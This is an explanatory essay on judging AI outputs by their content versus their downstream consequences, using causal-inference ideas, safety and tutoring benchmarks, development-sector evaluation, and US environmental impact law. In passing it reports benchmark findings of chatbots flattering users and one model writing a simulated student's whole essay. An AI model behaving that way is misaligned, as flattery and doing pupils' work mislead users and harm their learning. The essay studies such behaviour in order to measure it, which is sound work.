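# Evaluating AI Outputs by Their Downstream Consequences

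## Two ways to judge what an AI system produces

People can judge what an AI system produces, such as a chatbot's answer or a video site's recommendation, in two ways. A *content judgement* assesses an output from the output and its context alone, for example by checking its facts or looking for insults or dangerous instructions. A *consequence-based evaluation* assesses an output, a policy or a whole system by how its use affects people or the world. The two can differ. For example, a medical chatbot's reply may contain no errors, yet patients who read it may put off seeing a doctor.

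Most testing of AI models relies on content judgement, partly because a computer can grade thousands of answers overnight without involving any users. Measuring consequences has a longer history in other fields, and three older practices supply many of the methods. In an environmental impact assessment, planners predict what a dam or motorway will do to its surroundings before an authority approves it. Audits of recommender systems, the software that picks what a feed or video site shows next, compare the platform's selection with an alternative. In a lift study, an advertiser withholds an ad from a random group of people to measure how many purchases the ad caused.

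### Making a content judgement

A content judgement compares an output with a standard and uses a rule to turn the comparison into a score. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods in safety testing. Some testers give the model multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score but measure whether the model recognises harmful content, not whether it would write any. Others use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, which quickly labels each response "safe" or "unsafe" but gives no reasons. Others ask a general-purpose language model to judge the response, though a change in writing style alone can alter its verdict.

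Li and colleagues trace much of the inconsistency between classifiers and judges to vague or unstated standards, and their benchmark, DiagSafe, has a separate rubric for every prompt. Each safety item describes one harm that a response to that prompt might do and lists exemptions, such as an explicit refusal or a purely conceptual discussion. A response counts as unsafe if it triggers at least one item and no exemption applies. Eight more yes-or-no items produce a usefulness score from 0 to 3. A bare refusal scores 1, so a model cannot get the top score by refusing everything.

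Rubric scores are usually simple to calculate. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, a judge model marks each criterion in a rubric as met or unmet, and the score is the share met, multiplied by ten. One answer about muscle contraction names the energy source and the proteins involved but leaves out how the proteins detach from each other, so it meets two of the three criteria and scores 2/3 × 10 = 6.67.

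Researchers then check the automatic rater against people. *HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice on privacy, safety and security, compared the rater's scores with scores assigned by hand and revised the descriptions of some criteria until agreement stopped improving. The correlation reached 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on more subjective criteria about how the advice is delivered. Li and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human labels on 95% of sampled responses when it had the prompt's own rubric, and on 87% when it had only a generic instruction. High agreement is evidence that the rater applies the standard as a careful person would, but it doesn't show how responses affect users, because the people who wrote the reference labels were also judging the responses themselves.

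A tester can grade a whole model by combining verdicts on single responses. *AILuminate* (2025) describes how the industry association MLCommons does this. MLCommons gives the model prompts meant to provoke bad responses, and an ensemble of models marks whether each response violates a written standard that defines twelve categories of hazard. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a chatbot earns "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system based on the best small open-source models. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses.

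The documentation acknowledges the limits of such a grade. It distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. It states that the hazard taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". Under the rule on specialised advice, for example, a response containing medical or financial advice is acceptable if it carries a disclaimer, such as a recommendation to consult a qualified professional. A rater can see whether the disclaimer is there, but not whether anyone reads it or consults the professional, which are consequences of the response.

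Some rubrics try to close this gap by building a theory of an output's consequences into their criteria. *MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scores an AI maths tutor's replies on six yes-or-no criteria. One of these, solution scope control, penalises a reply that goes beyond the step where the pupil is stuck. *REAT* (2026) addresses the same concern with a scale from 0, for a tutor that simply hands over the full solution, to 4, for one that guides the pupil to make the key inference alone. Both rubrics assume that pupils learn more when they do the reasoning themselves. That assumption is reasonable, but scoring replies does not test it. A reply with full marks resembles the replies good teachers give, but only a test of the pupil can establish that the pupil learned something.

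### First-order and downstream effects

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) offer terms for what content judgement captures and what it leaves out. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, which can be judged for accuracy, toxicity, bias or stereotyping. Second-order effects are the longer-term outcomes that may follow from use, such as changes in users' behaviour or in the workforce. A footnote adds third-order effects, the broader changes that may result from AI's role in society.

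*Reality Check*, a position paper, also matches evaluation methods to each order of effect. Benchmarking, which runs a model through a fixed set of tasks entirely by computer, can measure only first-order effects. Testing that also includes laboratory and real-world settings can measure second-order effects. For third-order effects, the paper proposes programme evaluation, which assesses how well something works in the real world, such as whether AI assistants improve the quality of work. The paper argues for new kinds of testing but does not itself measure any second-order effect.

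An effect is *downstream* when something beyond the output has changed, whether a person's behaviour, skill, belief or health, or the working of an institution. The output itself is an "effect" only in a weak sense, because nothing has yet changed for anybody when a model prints a sentence. Downstream effects need not be "longer-term", since a driver who follows a wrong direction from a chatbot can suffer the result within a minute. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), for instance, lists possible effects of repeated chatbot use on thinking, relationships, emotions and agency.

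Papers also differ on where second-order effects end and third-order effects begin. A later framework, *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), divides effects into primary, secondary and tertiary. It classifies altered workflows and job roles as secondary, and the resulting changes in a firm's productivity and profit as tertiary. "Downstream effect" covers every effect beyond the output itself, wherever a paper draws the line between second and third order.

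### Outputs, policies and systems

In a consequence-based evaluation, the evaluator has to choose whether to assess a single output, a policy or a whole system before measuring anything. For a single output, the evaluator might ask whether a particular reply led a patient to stop taking a medicine. A policy is a rule for producing outputs, such as "give a hint before giving a solution", and the evaluator compares the same product under two rules. For a whole system, *CIRCLE* adopts a standard definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. In practice, people who get access to a system also get its interface, its reminders and any habits that form around it, and the effect of access includes all of these.

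A finding about a system, a policy or a single output does not carry over to the others. A tutoring system may help pupils on the whole even though its policy on hints holds them back, and a good policy on hints will still occasionally produce a hint that confuses a child. Some effects do not come from any single output. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues give the example of "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop during exchanges with a chatbot, and attribute it to cumulative patterns of interaction. A reviewer who checked such a conversation one message at a time might not find any message that caused the harm.

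### Potential outcomes and the average effect

To call something an effect of an AI system is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians write this comparison in terms of *potential outcomes*. Take a pupil who may or may not get an AI tutor, and let Y stand for the result of a later exam, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Y(1) is the pupil's result with the tutor and Y(0) is the same pupil's result without it; the number in brackets marks the condition, not the result. The effect of the tutor on this pupil is

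Y(1) − Y(0),

which equals 1 if the tutor turns a fail into a pass, −1 if it turns a pass into a fail, and 0 if it makes no difference.

Nobody can observe this quantity. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and then takes a test. We can observe the child's score only under the programme the child followed. The score the child would have got under the other programme is the *counterfactual*.

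Comparing the same pupil before and after getting the tutor does not solve the problem. Suppose a pupil fails a test in January, gets the tutor, and passes in June. By June the pupil is five months older and has had five months of lessons, and might have passed without the tutor. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) therefore treats one person at two times as two separate units. That makes four potential outcomes, of which an observer sees only two. The observer does not see how the pupil would have done in January with the tutor, or in June without it.

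What researchers can estimate is an average. Over a stated population,

average effect = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0).

The mean of the individual differences equals the difference between the two means. Holland points out that this equality makes the subject workable, because the two means can come from different people. Pupils with the tutor provide information about the first mean and pupils without it about the second, so no pupil has to be in both groups.

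The method fails if the groups differ in some other way that matters. *A First Course in Causal Inference* illustrates this with a simulation of 500 patients in which a treatment worsens the average outcome by about 0.5 points. An imaginary doctor who can foresee every patient's response treats only those whom the treatment will not hurt. The treated patients then do 2.17 points better than the untreated, so the harmful treatment appears to help. A second doctor, who decides by coin flip, gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true effect. Pupils who choose for themselves whether to use a tutor resemble the first doctor's patients more than the second's, because those who expect to benefit are more likely to sign up.

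The notation also rests on two assumptions. The first is that there is no *interference*, meaning that one pupil's tutor does not change another pupil's result, as it would if pupils passed its explanations on to their friends. The second is that the treatment is one definite thing. If the company behind the tutor replaces the underlying model halfway through the term, "having the tutor" means different things in October and December, and the average effect combines the effects of both versions. The alternative must also be definite because, as Holland stresses, an effect is always relative to some other cause. A tutor might raise results compared with no help but lower them compared with a human teacher.

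The same notation applies to a policy, where Y(1) is the result of giving hints first and Y(0) is the result of giving solutions immediately. It also applies to a single output, but a particular reply in a particular conversation reaches one person once, so there is no group to average over. Estimates of average effects therefore usually concern policies and systems.

### An invented example: the maths tutor

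In a hypothetical example, a school gives some of its pupils an AI maths tutor for a term. Reviewers check the tutor's answers and find that every one is correct, clear and suitable for the pupil's age. After the term, all the pupils sit an exam without help. Of those who had the tutor, 57% pass, compared with 60% of those who did not.

If the two groups were alike to begin with, the average effect of the tutor on passing the exam is 57% − 60%, or −3 percentage points. The reviewers examined the answers, which were good, so this result does not show that they made a mistake. Perhaps the answers were so good that pupils finished their homework quickly and got less practice. Reviewers would then have found no fault in any single answer, and homework marks might even have gone up.

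The figure of −3 points is the system's average effect on pupils, and very different patterns of individual effects can produce it. The table shows two such patterns for 100 pupils.

| Pupils who would | If the tutor changes few results | If the tutor changes most results |
|---|---|---|
| pass with or without the tutor | 57 | 17 |
| pass only with the tutor | 0 | 40 |
| pass only without the tutor | 3 | 43 |
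| fail with or without the tutor | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, 57 pupils would pass with the tutor and 60 without it. In the left-hand column, the tutor makes three pupils fail and helps nobody pass. In the right-hand column, the extreme case, it helps 40 pupils pass and makes 43 fail, and a school that could identify the two groups would want to keep the tutor for the 40. The two cases cannot be told apart from the overall pass rates, because each pupil sat the exam under only one condition.

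## Deciding when judging the content is not enough

A school can find out whether an AI maths tutor works by setting an exam. For most AI systems, learning what the outputs lead to takes longer and costs more, and some harms are irreversible by the time anyone can measure them. Evaluators therefore need criteria for deciding when judging the content is enough and when they have to study the consequences.

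### The case for judging content

Judging content is fast and cheap. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade 48,540 simulated conversations with ten AI models on 809 criteria, such as whether the model flatters the user. A trial with human participants could hardly cover that many behaviours before the developers replaced the models. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue for measuring outcomes but concede that long studies of real users are expensive, and they still see a use for benchmarks in rapid development.

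Judging content can also prevent harm. A filter can block instructions for making a nerve agent before anyone reads them, whereas a study of consequences can begin only after people have received the output. If the possible harm is a death or an epidemic, waiting for outcome data means allowing that harm to happen.

Responsibility is also clearer when evaluators judge content. If a chatbot states a lethal dose as a safe one, the mistake is in the output, and the developer cannot blame the reader for it. Consequences also depend on the user's choices, other people's advice and luck. Denton and colleagues, who want developers to look much further ahead, acknowledge that long-term outcomes are hard to attribute to particular model behaviours, because people use AI amid many other personal and social influences. With a rule about content, developers also know in advance what counts as a violation.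 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a few absolute prohibitions for especially high-stakes behaviour, partly because specific rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. In most other situations, Anthropic wants the model to weigh the circumstances, since fixed rules may fail to anticipate them.

Finally, some outputs are wrong regardless of their consequences. A chatbot that invents a court ruling has misinformed the lawyer using it, even if the lawyer checks the reference and deletes it. Mondal and Bhardwaj make a related point about courts and clinics, where the law requires that people be able to see and contest the reasons for a decision. A decision can fail that requirement even if its result is good. Unlike the arguments from speed and cost, this one would hold even if measuring outcomes were free.

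### The case for judging consequences

Evaluators cannot tell from an output's content what users will do with it. They often report a "hallucination rate", the share of answers that contain made-up facts. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that this rate does not show whether users notice and correct the errors or copy them into other documents. Two systems with the same rate can therefore do very different amounts of damage. Correct outputs can also cause problems, for example when staff spend more time verifying them than the outputs save, or when a public-service chatbot gives accurate information in a format that people with disabilities cannot use.

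Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 documented cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which AI systems scored well on tests but had disappointing results. They describe three recurring faults: testers measure something convenient instead of what matters, mistake performance with AI help for lasting ability, and report averages that hide harm to particular groups. The cases show that the problem occurs in several fields, but they are not a random sample of AI systems, so they don't show how common it is.

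Some of the 28 cases are arguments for judging content better. In one, about 40% of a coding assistant's programs contained security vulnerabilities, which a competent reviewer could find by reading the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous responses in real use. Reviewers could catch those responses by reading real conversations as well as test questions. The cases about lasting ability are harder to address this way. A student may complete every exercise with a chatbot but be unable to do any of them alone a month later, and even a difficult test of the chatbot's answers cannot measure that.

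*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by Denton and colleagues at Google, extends this argument to months and years of use. Developers train chatbots largely on people's ratings of individual replies. These ratings record how satisfied people are at that moment, which can differ from how much they benefit. Denton and colleagues call this narrow focus "alignment myopia". They divide well-being into four facets and compare the immediate value of AI in each with its possible long-term harms.

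| Facet | Immediate value | Possible long-term cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | less mental effort, faster work, help with missing skills | weaker critical thinking, recall and expertise |
| Social health | companionship, practice for difficult conversations | less patience with other people, withdrawal |
| Affective well-being | comfort at any hour | emotional dependence, lower resilience |
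| Identity and agency | a place to explore one's identity without being judged | less trust in one's own judgement, loss of purpose at work |

Outputs that are each harmless may also add up to harm that extends beyond the individual user. If AI lets each worker produce more, managers may come to expect the higher output from everybody, so workers spend the time they saved on more work and become fatigued.

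Much of the paper is synthesis and argument rather than measurement, and the evidence behind its claims varies. Its discussion of skill loss cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise gradually eroded. Its discussion of collective memory mostly reports what researchers fear might happen. The paper also includes evidence of benefits, such as lower chronic loneliness among users of AI companions who already have a moderate social network. Denton and colleagues do not claim that training on short-term ratings is the only cause of the harms they list. Their paper gives good reasons to measure these outcomes but doesn't establish how large the effects are.

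### Expected and actual consequences

"Judging an output by its consequences" can mean two things. The *actual* consequences are whatever happened. The *expected* consequences are the possible results, each weighted by its probability given what was known when the system produced the output:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ,

where p is the probability of a result and v is its value.

A case from Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, shows the difference. A 55-year-old man with chest pain has a life expectancy of 65. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If 70 is the average for those who survive it, his expected age at death with the operation is

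0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8 years,

or 3.8 years more than without it. Suppose a chatbot explains these figures correctly and recommends the operation, and the man dies in surgery. The advice had a terrible result, but it was still good advice. Marking it down because of the death would be *outcome bias*, the error of letting luck affect a verdict on the quality of a decision.

People readily make this error. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and some of the cases differed only in their outcome. In a heart case, the physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The averages were 1.78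 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but among the 44 who thought it should not, the averages were still 1.71 and 0.96.

Baron and Hershey name two situations in which outcomes are legitimate evidence about a decision. If a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some reason to suspect a bad decision. And over a series of similar decisions, outcomes show what the probabilities are. The second situation is common with AI, because a chatbot may give nearly the same advice to thousands of people. A single death after surgery is very weak evidence that the chatbot's advice was wrong, but if 20% of the patients it sent to surgery died, the figure of 8% was wrong for those patients and the advice needs to change.

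By the same reasoning, a bad output is still bad when luck prevents it from causing harm. For example, a reply that recommends a dangerous dose is bad even if the user never takes the medicine.

### An invented example: the perfect filter

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers in a month, and 100 of them lead to harm that would not otherwise have happened. A content filter flags 2,000 answers, including 40 of those 100.

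| | Led to harm | Did not lead to harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 997,940 | 998,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged answers that led to harm, which here is 40/2,000 = 2%. *Recall* is the share of harmful answers that the filter flagged, which here is 40/100 = 40%.

Both figures are possible even if the filter makes no mistakes. Suppose experts reread all million answers and agree with the filter every time. Its precision and recall are then both 100% against the rubric, but still 2% and 40% against harm. The 60 harmful answers it missed broke no rule. One might be an accurate description of a diet that a reader with an eating disorder took too far. The other 1,960 flagged answers broke a rule but did no harm, because their readers ignored them, knew better or asked a doctor first. A better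 classifier would not help, because harm depends on what people do with the answers, which the rubric doesn't measure.

The filter is still informative. One flagged answer in 50 leads to harm, compared with one in 10,000 overall, so flagged answers are 200 times as likely to lead to harm. Whether to block them depends on how severe the harm is. For each harmful answer it stops, the developer withholds 49 that would have done no harm, which is easier to justify when the harm is a death than when it is a wasted afternoon. Blocking also prevents less harm if users find the same answer elsewhere.

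Outcome bias can also distort how an evaluator interprets the 2%. Each of the 2,000 flagged answers may have carried a 2% risk of serious injury, in which case every flag was justified and 1,960 readers were lucky. Or 40 answers may have been dangerous and the rest harmless, in which case the rubric is far too broad. Both cases produce the same table. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to find out why the 1,960 answers led to no serious injury.

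### What developers and outside evaluators publish

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) surveyed what organisations report about the social impact of AI models. They examined 186 reports that developers issued with a model and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored the level of detail on each of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of the people who label data, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation and put it in context).

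Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from how the team gathered its sources. It searched for outside work on each subject, so the outside sources it found covered that subject, whereas it included developers' reports even if they ignored the subject. This difference less easily explains why reporting on environmental costs fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023. Some developers had already shown that they could provide the figures. In an interview, one developer's representative said that such evaluations often happen only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

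The scores measure how much detail the reports contain, not whether the evaluations were sound. Reuel and colleagues also designed the survey to cover only properties of the model itself, not downstream effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality. A developer could therefore get full marks on all seven subjects without having studied any users.

ImpactBench, published in October 2026, comes closer to measuring effects on users but still judges content. Each test is a six-turn conversation between an AI model and a second language model that plays a teenager or an adult. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that, across the ten models, the AI showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests for desirable behaviours but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of tests for undesirable ones. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a student under deadline pressure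 a complete essay. That may well be bad for learning, but the student was simulated, so the test could not measure any effect on learning. The project's website gives each model a letter grade for "Overall Impact", while the paper states that the benchmark measures "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves".

### Evaluation in stages

Development economists, who study programmes against poverty, disease and poor schooling, have had to decide when an AI product is worth an expensive trial. In *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, Abrol, Chia and colleagues propose four levels of evaluation and advise funders not to demand the fourth too early. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) adds a minimum for each level.

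The first level tests the model. Abrol and colleagues use the example of a helpline for pregnant women. A woman writes that she has had a headache and vomiting since the previous morning and cannot see properly, and the AI offers to connect her to a nurse. Evaluators compare this reply with an ideal one and give it 5 out of 5 for relevance, 4 for empathy and 5 for completeness, or 93% overall. The Playbook's minimum is 30 to 50 such test items, with experts reviewing the responses.

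The second level measures usage, at a minimum how many people try the product and how many return. The third examines what users think, feel and do, and should include an early warning sign of harm. Only the fourth, the impact evaluation, measures health, income or learning against a counterfactual. At that level, the Playbook calls for a sample large enough to detect the key outcomes, data on costs, and a single frozen version of the product or a small number of versions.

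The argument for this order is that it saves effort. A helpline that gives wrong answers or that nobody calls is unlikely to improve anyone's health, and both faults are easy to discover. However, passing an early level is much weaker evidence that a tool works than failing it is evidence that the tool doesn't. Abrol and colleagues themselves warn that heavy use of an AI tutor can go along with overreliance, which harms learning.

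FarmerChat, an advice service from the organisation Digital Green, spread widely before its evaluation reached the last level. It serves around 1.6 million farmers in six countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*. Digital Green improved the model's answers on a crop benchmark, and sign-ups rose by 21% after it removed a long registration form. In a survey in Kenya, about seven in ten users reported taking practical action on their farms because of the advice. The survey gave the team confidence to pay for randomised trials, but it cannot replace them. Farmers may misremember what they did or may have planned to do it anyway, and acting on advice does not guarantee a better harvest.

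IDinsight, a research organisation, suggests a different sequence in which evaluators run an impact evaluation once the model and product work, to establish a baseline. They then test later changes with quick experiments and proxies, and repeat the impact evaluation when the product, its users or the world have changed enough. This costs more at the start and risks spending the money on a version that soon disappears, but it gives the team early evidence on whether its quick measures are related to the outcome. The case for an early study is stronger for products that spread quickly or could do harm unnoticed.

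### Choosing a method and combining both

Judging the content is enough when the output is wrong in itself. Reviewers should also base the release decision on content when the possible harm is grave and irreversible and they can recognise the danger by reading the output. For minor faults, such as a clumsy summary, studying the consequences would usually take more effort than the answer justifies.

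An outcome study is necessary when a developer claims a benefit to users, such as better learning, or when the effect depends on how people respond to the output or builds up over repeated use. Disagreement among experts also suggests that a study is needed. When several specialists applied the same four ImpactBench criteria to the same conversations, pairs of them gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, and they agreed least about whether the AI was supporting a student's learning. If experts cannot agree on what good teaching looks like in a transcript, testing students is a better way to measure whether the AI helps them learn.

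Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that the cost of an outcome study should be compared with the cost of the harm it prevents, not with the cost of a benchmark. This comparison is fair only if the study could change a decision. A trial prevents no harm if its results arrive after the developer has withdrawn the product, but it may justify a large budget if its results could stop a national rollout.

Evaluators can use content rules as quick proxies and outcome studies to test the rules. The invented school might require its tutor to give a hint before a solution, and a language model can check thousands of replies against that rule every night. Once a year, the school can compare exam results for pupils whose tutor follows the rule with results for pupils whose tutor does not. The nightly score is some evidence of good teaching, rather than just style, only if the first group does better. Mondal and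 Bhardwaj propose a similar arrangement, with separate proxies for different kinds of user, and compare it to the way medical researchers validate biomarkers. Their proposal has no results so far. The school would need to repeat the check because a proxy that passes once can fail later.

The developer could check the filter in the same way, following up the 2,000 flagged answers and learning that about 2% led to harm. Finding the 60 harmful answers that the filter missed would be much harder, since a random sample of 10,000 unflagged answers would contain, on average, only 0.6 of them. Complaints and accident reports are a better place to look, and each case found there can suggest a new rule. But a developer should not have to wait for outcome data before banning instructions for nerve agents, because nobody could ethically release the instructions to see what happens.

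## Deciding which effects count and writing predictions that can be checked

A school that studies how an AI maths tutor affects its pupils has to choose which effects to look for. The tutor may change exam results, how much homework teachers set, how often pupils help each other and whether parents pay for private lessons. Nobody can measure all these effects. People who plan dams, mines and railways have faced the same choice for more than fifty years. In 1970 the United States enacted the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before deciding whether to allow them. Most other countries now have some form of this procedure, which is called *environmental impact assessment*.

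### The steps of an environmental impact assessment

An assessment usually has seven steps, though the details vary by country. A hypothetical example is a bypass that would carry traffic around a town and past a wetland.

*Screening* determines whether the project needs a full assessment. NEPA requires one for major federal actions that significantly affect "the quality of the human environment". Resurfacing an existing road would probably not qualify, but the bypass probably would.

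In *scoping*, the planners choose which effects to study, over what area and period, and which alternatives to compare. They might study traffic noise, wetland birds and trade in the town's shops. An effect they leave out will not appear in any later step, however large it turns out to be.

The *baseline* describes conditions without the project, including changes already under way. Suppose 100 pairs of a wading bird nest in the wetland and their number is falling by 2% a year. After five years without a road, about 90 pairs would remain. If the planners expect 85 pairs with the road, its predicted effect is a loss of about 5 pairs, not 15. Ecologists often strengthen this comparison with a before-after-control-impact design, in which they also count birds at a similar wetland with no road nearby.

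*Prediction* means forecasting how each chosen effect will differ from the baseline. The planners then judge each effect's *significance*, or how much it matters. This depends on its size, duration and reversibility, but also on values. Losing 5 pairs of a common duck is less serious than losing 5 of the last 20 pairs of a rare wader.

*Mitigation* means avoiding, reducing or making up for harm, for example by moving the route or building a noise barrier. The agency then has two predictions, one without these measures and one with them, and the second depends on how well the measures work. The agency publishes its findings in an environmental impact statement and makes its decision. NEPA does not require it to choose the least harmful option.

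*Follow-up* comes after approval. In *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues divide it into monitoring, evaluation, management and communication, plus governance, the arrangements that ensure the other four happen. For the bypass, someone would count the birds, compare the count with the predicted 85 pairs, restore more reed bed if there were fewer, and tell residents the result. The professional association for impact assessment has published 17 principles for follow-up. They make the developer accountable for it and call for clear performance criteria, adequate resources and monitoring over the project's whole life.

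Pinto and colleagues note that critics often describe official follow-up of individual projects as neglected or poorly developed. Incentives help explain this, since a developer needs the predictions to get its permit but gains little afterward from finding out that they were wrong.

### Direct, indirect and cumulative effects

In 1978, the White House Council on Environmental Quality issued rules under NEPA that distinguished three kinds of effect. *Direct effects* occur at the same time and place as the action that causes them, like the noise of building the bypass. *Indirect effects* come later or farther away but are still reasonably foreseeable. If the bypass attracts builders to the land beside it, the houses they build are an indirect effect. A *cumulative effect* results when the project's effects add to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions.

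Cumulative effects are easy to miss when each assessment covers one project. For example, four factories might each want to discharge 3 tonnes of a pollutant a year into a river whose fish die if it receives more than 10. Each factory's assessment can correctly state that 3 tonnes would not kill the fish, yet the four together would discharge 12. A developer can also create this problem deliberately by splitting one large project into several small ones, a practice called "segmentation" that US courts have treated as unlawful. Follow-up has the same weakness, since monitoring one factory reveals little about the river as a whole. The association's principles therefore suggest monitoring whole areas as well as single projects.

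### The railway in *Seven County*

Anyone who counts indirect effects has to decide where to stop. The US Supreme Court addressed this question on 29 May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A coalition of seven Utah counties and a railway company wanted to build 88 miles of track from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network, so that trains could take the waxy crude oil extracted there to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The project needed permission from the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency.

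*Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, arranges the railway's possible effects by their distance from the track. The closest are the effects of building and running the line, which everyone agreed the Board had to study. The "upstream" effects come next, from the extra oil drilling that the line was meant to encourage. The "downstream" effects would be more trains on other lines, with a risk of accidents and spills, and finally air pollution and greenhouse gases from refining the oil hundreds of miles away.

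The Board's impact statement and its supporting documents ran to more than 3,600 pages. They covered water, noise, land use and the sage grouse, a ground-nesting bird, and estimated the number of new oil wells. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups argued that the Board should have studied the drilling and refining more fully. A federal appeals court agreed and cancelled the approval. According to *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025), the court reasoned that expanding oil production was the railway's undisputed purpose. The court also held that the Board had the power to prevent the effects of drilling and refining, because it could refuse permission if the environmental harm outweighed the benefits.

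The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8 to 0, with Justice Kavanaugh writing for a majority of five. According to ELR's case summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the majority found that the appeals court had not given the Board the "substantial deference" that NEPA requires, and had wrongly required the Board to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway. The Board needed to assess only the effects of the railway itself, which it had done.

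Under this reasoning, an effect can count even if it occurs far from the project. The majority accepted that an assessment may have to cover polluted run-off that harms fish many miles down a river, or emissions that drift downwind, because these come from the project itself. Drilling and refining differ because other companies would carry them out as separate projects that the Board does not regulate. In the majority's view, a separate project breaks the chain of causation for legal purposes. Courts should normally accept the agency's judgment about where one project ends and another begins, because this is a factual question.

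Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. Her opinion relied on a 2004 precedent, quoted in Holland & Hart's *SCOTUS Reins in NEPA*, that an agency is not responsible for impacts "it could not have lawfully acted to avoid". She concluded that the Board had no authority to reject the railway over harm done by the products it would carry, so it did not have to study that harm. An agency that does have such authority would have to consider the downstream harm under the concurrence, unless it could reasonably call the link too remote. The majority opinion might let the same agency leave the harm out by classing it as the effect of someone else's project.

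One practical reason for a limit is that every effect has further effects, and even the railway's opponents did not claim that the Board had to study them all. Impact statements also averaged more than 600 pages and took four to five years before Congress set general limits of 150 pages and two years in 2023. The majority argued that long reviews and lawsuits had made railways, wind turbines and housing scarcer and more expensive. The *Texas Law Review* essay objects that the Court cited no evidence for this and largely ignored NEPA's benefits. Agencies often make a project less harmful after assessing its effects, although NEPA does not require them to.

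Kranz and Perls instead criticise the assumption, made in both opinions, that other agencies would review the drilling and refining. But most US environmental laws regulate pollution one source and one pollutant at a time, so no agency may ever examine the combined effect on people who live near several sources. They also find it unclear whether the Court excluded such effects as a matter of law or only told judges to defer to agencies that exclude them. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) likewise leaves open whether the Court clarified the existing standards for judges or announced new ones.

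### Legal limits and causal limits

The Court decided what the Board had to study, not what the railway would cause. If companies drill more wells because they can ship oil by rail, those wells are an effect of the railway whether or not they appear in any document.

Working out what a project causes requires comparing what happens with it to what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies drill 100 wells after the railway opens but would have drilled 60 of them anyway and sent the oil by lorry. The railway's effect is then 40 wells. Likewise, if the refineries would otherwise have processed other crude oil, the railway adds less pollution than the total from refining the Utah oil. Opponents of a project can overstate its effects by skipping this comparison, and supporters can understate them by leaving out drilling and refining altogether.

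Responsibility is a third matter. The oil companies would choose to drill, and a critic may reasonably blame them more than the Board. But the railway would still be one of the causes, because an event can have several necessary causes.

In June 2025 the Department of the Interior approved an expansion of the Bull Mountains mine in Montana, whose coal goes to Japan and South Korea. Citing the Supreme Court's ruling, the department stated that it did not have to analyse the effects of burning the coal, because it had no control over the burning and the effects were too remote in time and place. Whether or not the law required that analysis, people who mine coal for export expect someone to burn it. An evaluator who leaves out such an effect should record it as "not studied", because readers can mistake a blank in a table of results for a zero.

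### US rules on indirect and cumulative effects since the ruling

US agencies now have to study less than they did for most of NEPA's history. According to Kranz and Perls, the Council on Environmental Quality required agencies to consider certain cumulative effects from 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022 through 2024. In February 2025 the council withdrew all its NEPA rules, leaving each agency to write its own, and told agencies in its guidance to avoid the concept of cumulative effects.

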